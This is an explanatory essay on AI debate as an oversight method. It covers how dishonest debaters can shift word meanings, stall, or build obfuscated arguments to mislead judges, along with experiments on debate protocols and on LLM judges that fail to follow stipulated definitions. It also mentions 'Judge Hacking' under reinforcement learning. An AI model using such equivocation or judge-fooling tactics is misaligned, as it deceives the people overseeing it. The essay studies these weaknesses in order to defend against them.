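An invented example shows how far this can go. Someone asks whether the water from a village well is safe to drink. A debater answers "The water is safe" and enters a definition, according to which "safe" means "below the legal limit of 10 units" of a certain contaminant. Two child claims support the answer:

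- The legal limit is 10 units.
- A reliable sample of the water reads 8 units.

In this invented case the contaminant begins to harm people at 5 units, so the water is harmful.

The link check finds nothing wrong. When the defining text replaces "safe", the parent claim is that the water is below the legal limit of 10 units, and the two children are true and establish it. The definition also passes Belnap's tests, because anyone can replace "safe" with the defining text, and adding the definition doesn't let anyone prove anything new about limits or samples. No word changes its meaning between parent and child, but the answer would still lead the person at the well to drink harmful water.

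The shift in meaning has moved to the top of the tree. "Safe" had its ordinary meaning in the question, but it has the debater's meaning in the parent claim. A rule that covers only parent and child claims will not catch this shift, because the question is neither.

### Putting the bridge claim in the tree

The remedy is to keep the asker's words at the top of the tree and give the defined term a label of its own, such as "safe-1". The top claim is "The water is safe to drink", with no special definition. It now has two children:

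- The water is safe-1, meaning below the legal limit of 10 units.
- If this water is safe-1, it is safe to drink in the sense of the question.

The conditional is the bridge claim that the term as defined still answers the original question. With the bridge claim in the tree, the reasoning from the simple case applies again. "Safe-1" has one fixed meaning, and the measurement claim is true under that meaning. If the top claim is false, the bridge claim must be false, so the opponent knows to attack it.

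The opponent can say that the asker wanted to know whether the water would harm anyone who drank it, that harm begins at 5 units, and that this water has 8. The judge then has to decide whether harm begins at 5 units and what the asker meant by "safe". The first is an ordinary factual dispute, which the debaters can break down into claims about studies and doses. But measuring the water can't settle what the asker meant. If the question came from a family about to drink from the well, the judge should probably reject the bridge claim. If it came from a lawyer who wanted to know whether the owner was breaking the law, "below the legal limit" might be the right meaning, and the answer could stand.

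The bridge claim should also be about the case in hand. Suppose it said instead that all water below the legal limit is safe to drink. That is false in this example, so even if this well had only 3 units, the opponent could defeat the claim by pointing to another well with 7, and the debater would lose with a correct answer. If the claim is only about this well, the debater can defend it at 3 units by showing that the water is below the level at which harm begins, but cannot do so at 8 units.

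The debater could respond to an attack by defining the asker's word too, for example by saying that "safe to drink" means "harmless to a healthy adult". But that definition needs another bridge claim, because the family may have a baby. Each new definition creates a new gap between the defined term and the question, so the judge eventually has to compare the two without a definition. The asker may not have had an exact meaning in mind, especially if she had never heard of the contaminant.

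The bridge claim keeps the ambiguity in the debate but puts it in one place where the opponent can attack it, instead of letting it surface in whichever child claim is convenient. This is an improvement only if the judge treats the bridge claim as a serious question. A judge who considers it a formality will accept the misleading answer as before.

### Accepting only what holds on every reading

Under a rival rule that fixes no definition, the judge accepts a claim only if it is true on every admissible reading and rejects it only if it is false on every one. The rule comes from supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vagueness. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on all admissible ways of making it completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

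Fine treats ambiguity in the same way. Suppose John has gone to the river to fish. "John went to the bank" is then neither true nor false, because it is true of the river bank and false of the money bank. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true because it holds on either reading, provided "bank" has the same sense on both sides of "or". If it meant the money bank before "or" and the river bank after it, the sentence would be false, because John did not go to the money bank and did go to the river bank. Each reading in Fine's theory therefore applies to everything at once, and a judge would have to apply each one to the whole debate tree.

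Fine's main argument for the theory is about such connections. Imagine a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of being small. "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all undecided. "The blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both, but "the blob is pink and small" is undecided. A judge who marked each short claim as true, false or undecided and then combined the marks could not distinguish the two combined claims, because each joins two undecided claims. Checking every reading does distinguish them, because no reading makes the blob both pink and red, while some make it both pink and small.

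The rule blocks the X1/X2 exploit without anyone having to ask what X means. "X is true" holds only on X1, and "X implies Y" holds only on X2, so the judge can't accept either step. The result is stronger if the judge considers the two steps together, because the combined claim "X is true, and X implies Y" is false on both readings.

If the premises of a valid argument are true on every admissible reading, so is its conclusion, because on each reading the conclusion follows from true premises. A debater therefore can't start from claims that the judge has rightly accepted and validly reach one that is false on some admissible reading.

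In the water example, we first assume that "safe" has two admissible readings, "below the legal limit" and "below the level at which harm begins". The table adds two other possible samples, and its last column shows what happens if "safe" can also mean "entirely free of the contaminant".

| Sample | Below the legal limit of 10? | Below the harm level of 5? | Verdict on "the water is safe" | Verdict with the third reading |
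|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | Yes | Yes | Accept | Undecided |
| 8 units | Yes | No | Undecided | Undecided |
| 12 units | No | No | Reject | Reject |

At 8 units the judge refuses to accept the misleading answer, even if neither debater has thought of the bridge claim. At 3 and 12 units, choosing between the two original readings of "safe" makes no difference, so nobody needs to define it. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* has a similar standard, by which a statement is precise enough for its context if all its relevant readings are acceptable or all are unacceptable. This gives debaters a sensible point to stop defining terms.

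A vague word can have infinitely many readings, but the judge doesn't always have to check them all. If the threshold for "safe" water could be anywhere from 5 to 10 units of a contaminant, the judge only needs to check the two ends. Water that passes at 5 passes at every higher threshold, and water that fails at 10 fails at every lower one. This shortcut doesn't work for a word with several independent sources of vagueness, such as which contaminants count, how much of each is acceptable and who is drinking the water.

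A debate has to produce a winner, so "undecided" is an awkward verdict. In the final round of the prime-number debate, neither side's count is true on every reading of "between". The judge would need a further rule, for example that a debater loses any supporting claim that remains undecided. That rule would defeat the dishonest debater here, but it would also punish an honest one who failed to rule out an irrelevant reading. A verdict of "undecided" also wouldn't tell the person at the well that the answer depends on the difference between a legal limit and a harmful dose, which she needs to know.

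The rule also fits badly with the way a debate tree narrows a dispute. If the threshold for "safe" could be 5 or 10 units, the claim "there is a level at which the water stops being safe" is true on every reading, but "it stops being safe at 5" and "it stops being safe at 10" are each true on only one. Fine accepts this consequence for baldness. On his theory, it is true that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, although the number varies between readings. In a debate tree, the opponent could ask which level the debater meant. The parent claim would be true, but the judge could not accept any child claim that named a specific level.

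Supervaluationism is also only one of several theories of vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* discusses it alongside many-valued logic and contextualism, and reports that in 2020 Fine himself challenged the logical possibility of a borderline case. This is less of a problem for a debate than for a theory of language, because a judge can use the rule as a cautious standard for accepting claims without believing that it explains truth.

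The more serious difficulty is deciding which readings are admissible. Fine's formal theory doesn't define the word. Officially, he says, "the notion of admissibility is primitive", and he explains it only informally, in terms of the ways a sentence can properly become more precise. If the third reading in the table is admitted, water at 3 units is no longer acceptable, and neither is any other water with a trace of the contaminant. A debater can therefore try to block a true claim by proposing a strained reading on which it fails, or to protect a false one by calling the damaging reading inadmissible.

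Context rules out some readings of an ambiguous statement but can leave others. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* gives the example of someone saying that Columbus's ship, the *Santa Maria*, was fast. In a conversation about fifteenth-century ships, nobody would take this to mean fast compared with a modern sailing boat. But it can still mean that the ship was capable of going fast, which the listener in the example accepts, or that it actually went fast, which the listener denies because the ship had to keep pace with smaller ones.

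"Admissible" may itself be vague. Fine discusses borderline cases of borderline cases, such as a man who is not clearly a borderline case of baldness. One option he considers is to treat anything that looks like a borderline case as a clear one. The judge would then have a definite list of admissible readings, but the list would be longer and would leave more claims undecided. Otherwise, the set of admissible readings has no sharp boundary, and debaters could argue about whether a reading belongs on the list, just as they argued about what "safe" meant. In the water example, the judge has to decide what the person at the well wanted to know before deciding whether "below the legal limit" is admissible. The bridge claim requires the same kind of decision.

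## What happened when human debaters had to commit to a meaning?

In 2019 and 2020 OpenAI ran debates between people under rules that came close to binding definitions. Debaters had to commit to particular claims, but not to define their terms. When OpenAI found that debaters could still choose what those claims meant, it gave their opponents the right to question them about it. No AI system took part and the work is several years old, but it appears to be the closest direct evidence on the subject.

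### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

Barnes and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful conceptual thinking but little calculation. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters could reliably get right, and that had only one right answer for anyone who understood them. Several candidates failed the last condition. The team noticed that the wording was loose and that a different answer was reasonable only when someone tried to write the dishonest argument.

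The team originally planned to show free-form debates to crowd workers and compare their accuracy with how well they did before seeing anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The team dropped this plan, partly because crowd workers rushed. But debates also failed to work reliably with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and revised the rules mainly by debating among themselves.

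Neither the first report, by Barnes and colleagues, nor the team's second, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020), includes a figure for how often judges got the answer right. Readers therefore can't tell whether judges were right close to 90% of the time, or how much any one rule contributed. When the team describes a rule as helpful, that is its designers' opinion, based on examples.

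### What commitment exposed

In one free-form debate, the honest debater asked what would happen if an iceberg froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, suggested one possible meaning, and added a new question. According to Barnes and colleagues, this debater was stalling. But a request for a definition sounds reasonable, and a judge who doesn't know the physics can't easily tell whether the person asking is confused or stalling. A rule requiring definitions would give such a debater more chances to stall.

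The team tried formal styles of argument, commitments made in advance, and rules that moved the debate to one disputed point at a time. It settled on rules under which both debaters write their arguments at the same time. Each then objects to the other's argument and concedes or contests the objections to their own. The debate continues on one contested objection. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.

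Debaters could no longer change the subject under these rules, but Barnes and colleagues found that every stricter format drew attention to ambiguity.

Ambiguous words become more useful when the rules stop debaters from changing the subject, because debaters are then committed to a sentence but can still choose how to read it. The team changed several things at once, so it's impossible to tell from its reports how much of the ambiguity came from losing other tactics and how much from the 250-character limit.

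### One question about an iceberg

The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" caused particular trouble. Barnes and colleagues list several points on which it is open:

- "The iceberg" can include the trapped air or mean only the ice.
- "Displacement due to" it can mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. The latter is larger, because it includes the space that the air takes up below the waterline.
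- "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the downward force the iceberg exerts. These differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up a little.
- The iceberg displaces air as well as water, and the phrase could cover either or both.

Any of these choices could determine whether a statement about displacement was true. A glossary entry for "iceberg" would have settled only one of them, and a debater limited to 250 characters had no room to specify the rest.

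Barnes and colleagues consider the argument that the water spills over when the air escapes. They work out what happens if the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of both ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice.

| The answer | What the honest debater does next |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Attacks the step from displacement to spilling, since only the ice's share has increased. |
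| Ice and air | Attacks the claim that the displacement increases, since the air escapes instead of sinking. |
| Neither, or no answer | Rephrases the question to meet any objection, then quotes the exchange to the judge as evidence of evasion. |

Either of the two direct answers shows where the mistake is. The third, "neither", is harder to deal with, and the team only says it hopes the honest debater could handle it. With so many possible readings, "neither" may be true, and a debater who meant the water pushed aside by the iceberg's weight would have to say it. The judge then has to decide whether the debater is being careful or evasive, which requires some understanding of displacement.

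### A definition on demand

Asking a debater what a term means works only if the debater can't tailor the answer to the current round. Cross-examination is meant to prevent such tailoring by putting the question to a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which has no information about later rounds. The opponent may ask the same question perhaps ten times, each time of a fresh copy, and choose which answer to show the judge. If the answers agree, the opponent attacks whichever step is false under that definition, and if they conflict, the opponent shows the judge the conflict.

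The copies can't communicate, so a debater without a settled meaning will probably give inconsistent answers. If each copy answers "only the ice" half the time and "ice and air" the other half, the chance that ten answers all agree is about 0.2%. However, letting the opponent choose which answer to show also hurts honest debaters. One who answers carelessly one time in twenty has a 40% chance of at least one slip in ten answers, and the opponent can show the judge that answer without the other nine.

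A glossary entry binds a debater because it is on record, while a cross-examination answer is binding because the debater's copy has no information about which answer will turn out to be convenient. Cross-examination has the important advantage that nobody has to guess in advance which words will cause trouble.

Definitions given on demand also have disadvantages. An answer covers one debater's use of a word in one claim, so the opponent has to ask again when the word reappears in a later claim. To catch a shift in meaning between a parent claim and its child, the opponent has to question copies of the debater from two rounds and compare their answers. A glossary entry covers every linked claim, and the judge can read it without waiting for a debater to quote it. An answer may also use words that need explaining. The rules allow questions about earlier answers, but somebody has to notice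 that an answer is unclear.

The two methods can be combined. Barnes and colleagues point out that debaters could use cross-examination before the main argument to build a set of claims that both accept. Debaters could record agreed meanings in the same way.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also claimed that, in theory, cross-examination extends the yes-or-no problems that debate can settle from a class called PSPACE to one called NEXP, which is thought to be much larger. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues had shown that a judge with limited computing power could settle any of these by watching a perfectly played debate. NEXP contains problems for which a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long, so adding a little to the problem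 can double the length of the proof.

No judge could read such a proof, but a saved copy of a debater can answer as if it had the whole proof written down, and the opponent can ask it for any line. Because the copy isn't told why the opponent wants that line, its only safe policy is to take every answer from one fixed proof. An opponent who knows that proof can then lead the debate to the faulty line. The gain from PSPACE to NEXP therefore comes from making a debater commit to far more than the judge could read.

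The argument assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that each can predict the other's answers, since they are copies of the same model. A reader objected that a debater would reasonably focus on its own side of the case, just as someone racing a twin to solve separate puzzles would ignore the twin's puzzle. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their training, though this was uncertain.

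The argument also assumes that there is something exact for the copy to reveal. A vague description of a computer's memory still refers to a definite string of digits, but "safe" or "obese" may not refer to anything so definite. If an honest debater has never decided where "obese" begins, ten copies of it may give ten different thresholds, and it will look as if it were cheating. Another reader raised a similar problem with "Are viruses alive?", which may have no right answer because it rests on a vague definition. The reader wrote that people can drop that question once they understand the complications, but they still have to choose when the question is whether to take action A or action B.

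### Notes for an absent partner

The OpenAI team couldn't save copies of people, so one of its substitutes was an untested guessing game for teams of two, in which a debater's absent partner answers the same question. Readers found ways to abuse it besides blind guessing. The accuser's partner reads the whole debate, so a debater could make an accusation just to pass on information. If each debate allowed only one accusation, a dishonest team could use it up early to stop the honest team from making one.

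One reader suggested limiting the accuser to yes-or-no questions and awarding the win if the two partners' answers differed. Nobody would then have to guess, but two dishonest partners could agree always to say yes. Another reader thought that yes-or-no questions would let some cheats escape, and compared them to a player in a word-guessing game who never settles on a word and, whenever the guesser gets close, switches to another that fits all the answers so far. Asking the absent partner for the word will expose this, unless the player wrote it down beforehand. It isn't enough to ask whether the player has a word in mind, because both partners can say yes.

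A dishonest debater may keep changing what "displacement" means. In the version of the team rule that Barnes and Christiano describe, questions about an earlier statement go to a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement. Debaters therefore have a reason to leave their partners clear notes about what they meant. In effect, these notes are a private glossary written in advance, which serves as the human substitute for cross-examination.

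### From "true" to "better"

By the end of 2020, judges decided which of two answers to a question was better, rather than whether a claim was true. Some claims are hard to call true or false, and Barnes and Christiano give the example of "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. Each debater broke the question into smaller questions and answered them, and the opponent could propose alternative answers.

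This helps an honest debater who doesn't want to call an ambiguous statement false. If the question is whether the iceberg's displacement increases, "yes, but only if you ignore the air" is a better answer than a plain "yes". But the change doesn't settle what a word means. A plain "yes" is better on one reading of "displacement" and a plain "no" on another, so a debater can still wait to see which reading is useful. The team kept cross-examination to deal with this.

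Two further rules tie the parts of an argument together. One adds a question to every round: which overall answer is better, given all the smaller answers? A debater can use it to object that the claims don't support the conclusion even if each is correct. The other makes debaters answer each of a side's questions on the assumption that the side's earlier answers were right. An honest debater can then say that "the displacement increases" has a 50% chance of being true, depending on what it means, and that if it is true, there is no chance that the water spills. The debater can thus point out the conflict without guessing which meaning the opponent intended. This works only if the judge uses the same reading of "displacement" for both answers, which the rule doesn't require.

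The team treated unclear wording in the puzzles as a separate problem. Debaters could ask a "question-definer" to rule on what a puzzle meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge, could read other puzzles from the book to see what simplifications they used, and saw neither the debate nor the answer. Barnes and Christiano wanted to keep disputes about the meaning of the question out of the debates because they considered these disputes mostly an artefact of the experiment. That was reasonable for their purposes, but the experiments provide little evidence about bridge claims because someone outside the debate settled what the question meant.

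### Exact words and hidden mistakes

The case for cross-examination is that a debater who answers consistently has committed to one argument, and the opponent can then find the flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano found that the opponent cannot always do this. In what they call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large number that is easy to prove composite (a product of smaller numbers) but extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about an honest proof.

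Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so hard. They were more worried about physics. As far as they could tell, for every puzzle they were studying, they could construct an obfuscated argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one.

Definitions don't help here, as Barnes and Christiano's recipe in formal logic makes clear. Suppose F is false and a debater wants to prove it. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims:

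- B implies A.
- If B implies A, then A is true.

Both of these are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The debater can defend "A implies F" in the same way with a third statement. This gives four claims, one of which is false, and each further round doubles the number of claims without adding another false one. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false.

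Every letter in this argument keeps the same meaning throughout, but the opponent still doesn't know which step is false. In the two-step argument about X and Y, the opponent knew which step to attack once the meaning of X was fixed. Binding definitions guarantee that a false conclusion rests on a false step somewhere, but the opponent still has to find it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with realistic computing power can establish only claims that have an argument short enough to write out in full, a far smaller class than NEXP.

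### Disputes over wording in longer debates

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) set looser limits on debaters than Barnes and Christiano did. Debaters at New York University argued over questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. Each turn could be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotations from the story. The judge saw the whole exchange, could ask what a debater meant, and decided when to end the debate. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

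The researchers then labelled the reasons for each wrong verdict, and a verdict could have more than one label. In 8% of these debates, the question depended on slight differences in meaning, and in 17% the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question. The percentages are consistent with a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so these would be about two debates and four debates respectively. The most common label, at 46%, was that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

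This is weak evidence that wording was not the main difficulty. Neither label records whether a debater changed a word's meaning between claims, and the labels don't cover debates that judges decided correctly despite a quarrel over words. The setting also made shifts in meaning easier to spot, because the judge could see all the arguments together and check some of them against the story. After every debate, participants rated how much each side had argued about facts and how much about semantics. Those ratings would be a better guide to how common such quarrels were.

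Even so, many of the questions were open to interpretation. In 10% of their ratings, debaters called the official answer completely arguable. Michael and colleagues told judges to choose the answer the question's author had marked correct. This gave everyone a fixed standard but turned some debates into guesses about what the author had in mind.

### Probabilities without a shared meaning

Prover-estimator debate is a later protocol designed to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. One system, the prover, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to know which one is false. UK AISI based its 2025 safety case sketch on this protocol. The sketch relies on stability, the assumption that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer.

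The protocol doesn't require the prover to give a term the same meaning in every claim. UK AISI acknowledges that a prover might define a term differently in different claims, producing an argument that looks valid but isn't, and calls this the gerrymandering concern.

The iceberg argument shows how this could work. Each of the prover's two claims is true on its convenient reading. An estimator that gives both a high probability has in effect accepted that the water spills. If it gives either one a low probability and the debate moves to that claim, the judge may find it true. The estimator needs a way to object to the two claims together, which separate probabilities don't provide.

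A longer debate would not solve the problem either. UK AISI measures the protocol against an imaginary procedure that would work through every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about each path. Debate is supposed to reach the same answer with a fraction of the work. But if the judge sees only the last claim on each path, even the full procedure might miss a definition that changes between paths, and a debate that imitated it perfectly would then make the same mistake.

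According to UK AISI, cross-examination avoids the problem because it punishes debaters for inconsistency between claims at the same level of the tree. UK AISI lists combining it with prover-estimator debate as an open problem.

### Protocols and training in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Her opponent, Bob, can win by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual claims. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

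Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice claims that two thirds are and do. If the assumption is not justified, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers in her favour. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one paper at random from those she counted. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could reverse the result, and she loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

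Equivocation breaks a step in the proof by Li and colleagues. They reason that if Alice's main answer is wrong, at least one of her answers about the smaller claims must be wrong too, so Bob has some chance of finding it. This follows because their model treats each smaller claim as a fixed yes-or-no problem with one correct answer, and accepts a breakdown only if correct answers to the parts give a correct answer to the whole. They assume that people can easily check whether a breakdown meets this condition.

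In the X1/X2 exploit, the judge agrees with Alice about X and about "X implies Y", and so accepts the false conclusion Y. Each of her smaller answers is correct by the judge's standards, so Bob has no chance of catching her, however many times the debate is repeated. In the model's terms, someone should have rejected her breakdown at the start. But "X, and X implies Y" looks like a standard valid argument, and the protocol has no rule for checking that X means the same thing in both places.

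Training results don't fill this gap. UK AISI noted in 2025 that most debate experiments had used reading-comprehension questions and simple rules with few levels of argument, which leaves little room for a meaning to shift from parent to child. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training in mathematical reasoning, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism, but most mathematical terms already have agreed definitions. A July 2026 research update on reinforcement learning in debate games reported more accurate proposals "alongside Judge Hacking". Greater accuracy doesn't show that debaters use words consistently, and debaters can exploit a judge in many ways without changing a word's meaning. Researchers could test for consistency by questioning saved copies of trained debaters about the same word in different claims, which OpenAI could only imitate with people.

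## Do human and machine judges keep to a stipulated meaning?

Even if both debaters use a word consistently, the judge may not. Suppose a glossary defines "iceberg" as the ice and any air sealed inside it, and both sides keep to that definition. A judge who pictures only the ice will accept the claim that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, although the claim is false under the glossary's definition. Penalizing the debaters can't prevent this error, because the judge is the one who changed the meaning.

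Going back to the ordinary meaning sometimes helps. In the village well example, a judge who forgot that "safe" meant "below the legal limit" and thought about health instead would reject the misleading answer. But honest debaters can't build an argument on definitions that the judge applies only some of the time.

### Redefining π

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling*, the organisers' paper (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), describes the eleven winners out of 99 entries. One winner, Redefine, has 1,244 questions that give a familiar word or symbol a new meaning. For example, one question redefines π as 462, and the model has to choose whether the first digit of π is 4, which follows the redefinition, or 3.

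In every series of models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the smallest model did better than guessing and the largest did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model did no better than guessing. They attribute this to larger models relying more heavily on what they learned in training, where π is almost always 3.14. Most of these models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, but instruction training did not reliably prevent the decline. On a similar task, which asked models to repeat a sentence without correcting its typo, performance fell more steeply with size in two series that had such training.

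The organisers also had people answer a sample of at least 50 Redefine questions, and the answers matched the redefinition every time. So people can follow a stipulation when it is one line above the question and they have nothing else to think about. This is little evidence of how well a judge would follow it when the word comes up again several rounds later, or how well someone would read a statute that gives a familiar word a special meaning, as the US tax code does with "dependent". Redefining π as 462 is too strange to forget, but a definition of "iceberg" that includes the trapped air is close enough to the ordinary meaning that a reader could drop it without noticing.

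*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a similar test with computer code. The first line of a Python program swaps the names of two standard functions, `print` and `len` (which measures length). The model then has to write a function that prints the length of x. After the swap, the correct code is `len(print(x))`, but large models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`. A computer running the program would always apply the swap, whereas a definition in a debate has an effect only if the judge applies it.

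These models are old, and today's models may well get the π question right. But the problem had not disappeared by 2025, when Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave models new values for well-known physical constants and units. Larger models again performed worse, and they also showed more false confidence. The wording of the prompt and the format of the answer affected the results, but neither stopped models from falling back on memorised values. A judge model that has memorised the real legal limit for a contaminant might similarly use that number instead of the one in the glossary.

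If larger models are worse at keeping to a stipulated meaning, that would help debate, which relies on a judge weaker than the debaters. But it would be unwise to count on this, because McKenzie and colleagues found that performance on some tasks falls as models grow and then recovers at larger sizes.

### One sentence in between

A debate judge usually reads other text between a definition and the claim that depends on it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested how much one intervening sentence can matter. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model from 2024, and all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words.

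In the paper's example, the prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse" and then asks it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each word. Without the instruction, the natural word (here "mouse") had an average probability of 18% and the other word ("letter") 0%. The model clearly picked up the redefinition, since with the instruction the natural word fell to 2% and the other word rose to 59%.

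They then put one sentence between the instruction and the question, without saying that it had anything to do with the redefinition.

| Instruction | Sentence in between | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | The model's preference reverses |
| "Letter" means "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | The model's preference reverses |
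| "Mouse" means "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Weaker, but no reversal |

The same sentences had hardly any effect when there was no redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model weighed the redefinition against the way the later sentence used the words, rather than treating it as a fixed rule. They found the same pattern with four other wordings of the instruction, which they tried on 56 pairs.

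The last row of the table is more relevant to debate than the reversals, though they are the most striking result. In that row, someone defines a word and then uses it in its ordinary sense, as a careless or dishonest debater might. In the third row, the later sentence only uses the word "mouse" for a mouse. The model then goes back to writing "mouse", which is hardly a mistake, since it was told how to read "letter", not to stop writing "mouse". Similarly, a judge who has read that "safe" means "below the legal limit" does no harm by thinking "below the legal limit".

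The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that their instruction is about how to interpret a word, but they measured which word the model would write next. A judge mostly has to interpret words that others have written. They also tested only one model, and without letting it reason before it answered. A larger model that reasons first might keep to the definition better, but Goworek and Dubossarsky cite work by Camassa and Shiller, who found that repeated contrary examples can override an explicit instruction, and that a model's scores on standard capability tests don't predict well how easily this happens.

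If the weakening also occurs in debates, a debater could weaken a definition without amending it by using the word in its ordinary sense shortly before the judge decides. A simple precaution would be to print the definition again next to the final claim. The experiment gives some support for this, since the redefinition had its full effect when it came directly before the question.

### Statutes made of invented words

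A model may also misapply a definition that has no ordinary meaning to compete with. For *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) wrote a program that generates short statutes out of made-up words. They tested text-davinci-003, the most capable GPT-3 model at the time. One of their test items has a section 1001 with three parts:

- (a) "Rolang" means any soultratessly or any parkinse.
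- (b) "Soultratessly" means any oxideney or any chastiles.
- (c) "Parkinse" means any portle or any frestes.

The prompt adds that Alexis is a portle, asks whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis, and tells the model to think step by step. The right answer is no, because a portle is a parkinse, so (c) applies to Alexis instead. GPT-3 restated all three definitions, then answered that (b) applied because Alexis is a portle.

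The researchers varied the number of alternatives in each definition and the number of levels of definitions. They also replaced the made-up words with codes such as "s88". In another test, they showed the model two worked examples before the question. The correct answer to half the questions was yes, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Alternatives per definition | Levels | Made-up words | Codes | Made-up words, after two worked examples |
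|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 70% | 68% | 98% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 66% | 97% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 70% | 81% |

GPT-3 is several generations old, so these percentages don't indicate what a current model would score. The kind of error is more informative. In about 97% of the errors that Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted with made-up words, GPT-3 applied a definition to somebody the definition didn't cover. The model did equally well when the same definitions were written as numbered sentences, so the legal layout didn't cause the errors. It often used the wrong entry. In one case it was given two correct examples and still answered a question about subsection (c)(2) by quoting (b)(2).

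GPT-3's accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. It got 77% right when asked whether section 1001(b) applied to Alexis, but only 52% when asked whether Alexis was a rolang "as per section 1001(b)". Alexis is a rolang, but not because of (b), so a model that attends only to the true part of the question will wrongly answer yes. A debater could mislead a judge in the same way by asking whether water is safe "under the glossary's definition" when it is safe for some other reason.

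A glossary whose entries use terms from earlier entries has the same nested structure as these statutes. A program can find the right entry and insert its text, as in the link check, so a judge model doesn't have to look it up, which GPT-3 did badly. Worked examples are also easy to add, though they helped less with three levels of nesting than with two.

The researchers also tested GPT-3 on 100 questions about real US tax law, where both problems can occur at once. Its best score was 71%, with the text of the law in the prompt. When they left the text out, GPT-3 sometimes supplied provisions from memory and got them wrong. In one answer it cited a paragraph about children and their descendants as if it covered brothers and sisters. Blair-Stanek and colleagues knew of no way to tell how much such memories also interfered when the correct text was in the prompt.

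### Judges of whole debates

Studies of debate judges use longer and more realistic exchanges, but the four below do not test whether judges apply a definition. They can only suggest where judges might lose track of one.

A judge who gets a debate as plain text has to work out which statements bear on which. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) took debates already mapped as graphs of supporting and attacking arguments, removed the links, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B to rank the arguments by strength. They compared the models' rankings with one that a standard formula calculates from the full graph, using a correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

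On debates with an average of 13 arguments, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain instruction and 0.46 with three worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. On the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, two of which had more than 30 arguments each, the best average was 0.35. These low correlations suggest that the models had trouble seeing which arguments depended on which. They don't prove that the models judged badly, because the formula ranks arguments by the links between them, not by whether they are true.

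When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments in the shorter debates without changing which ones supported or attacked which, Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34, even with worked examples. A definition applies to a claim wherever the two are in the text, so a judge who relies on order could overlook a definition from the first round. The obvious remedy is to show the links instead of making the judge infer them, but the study didn't test that.

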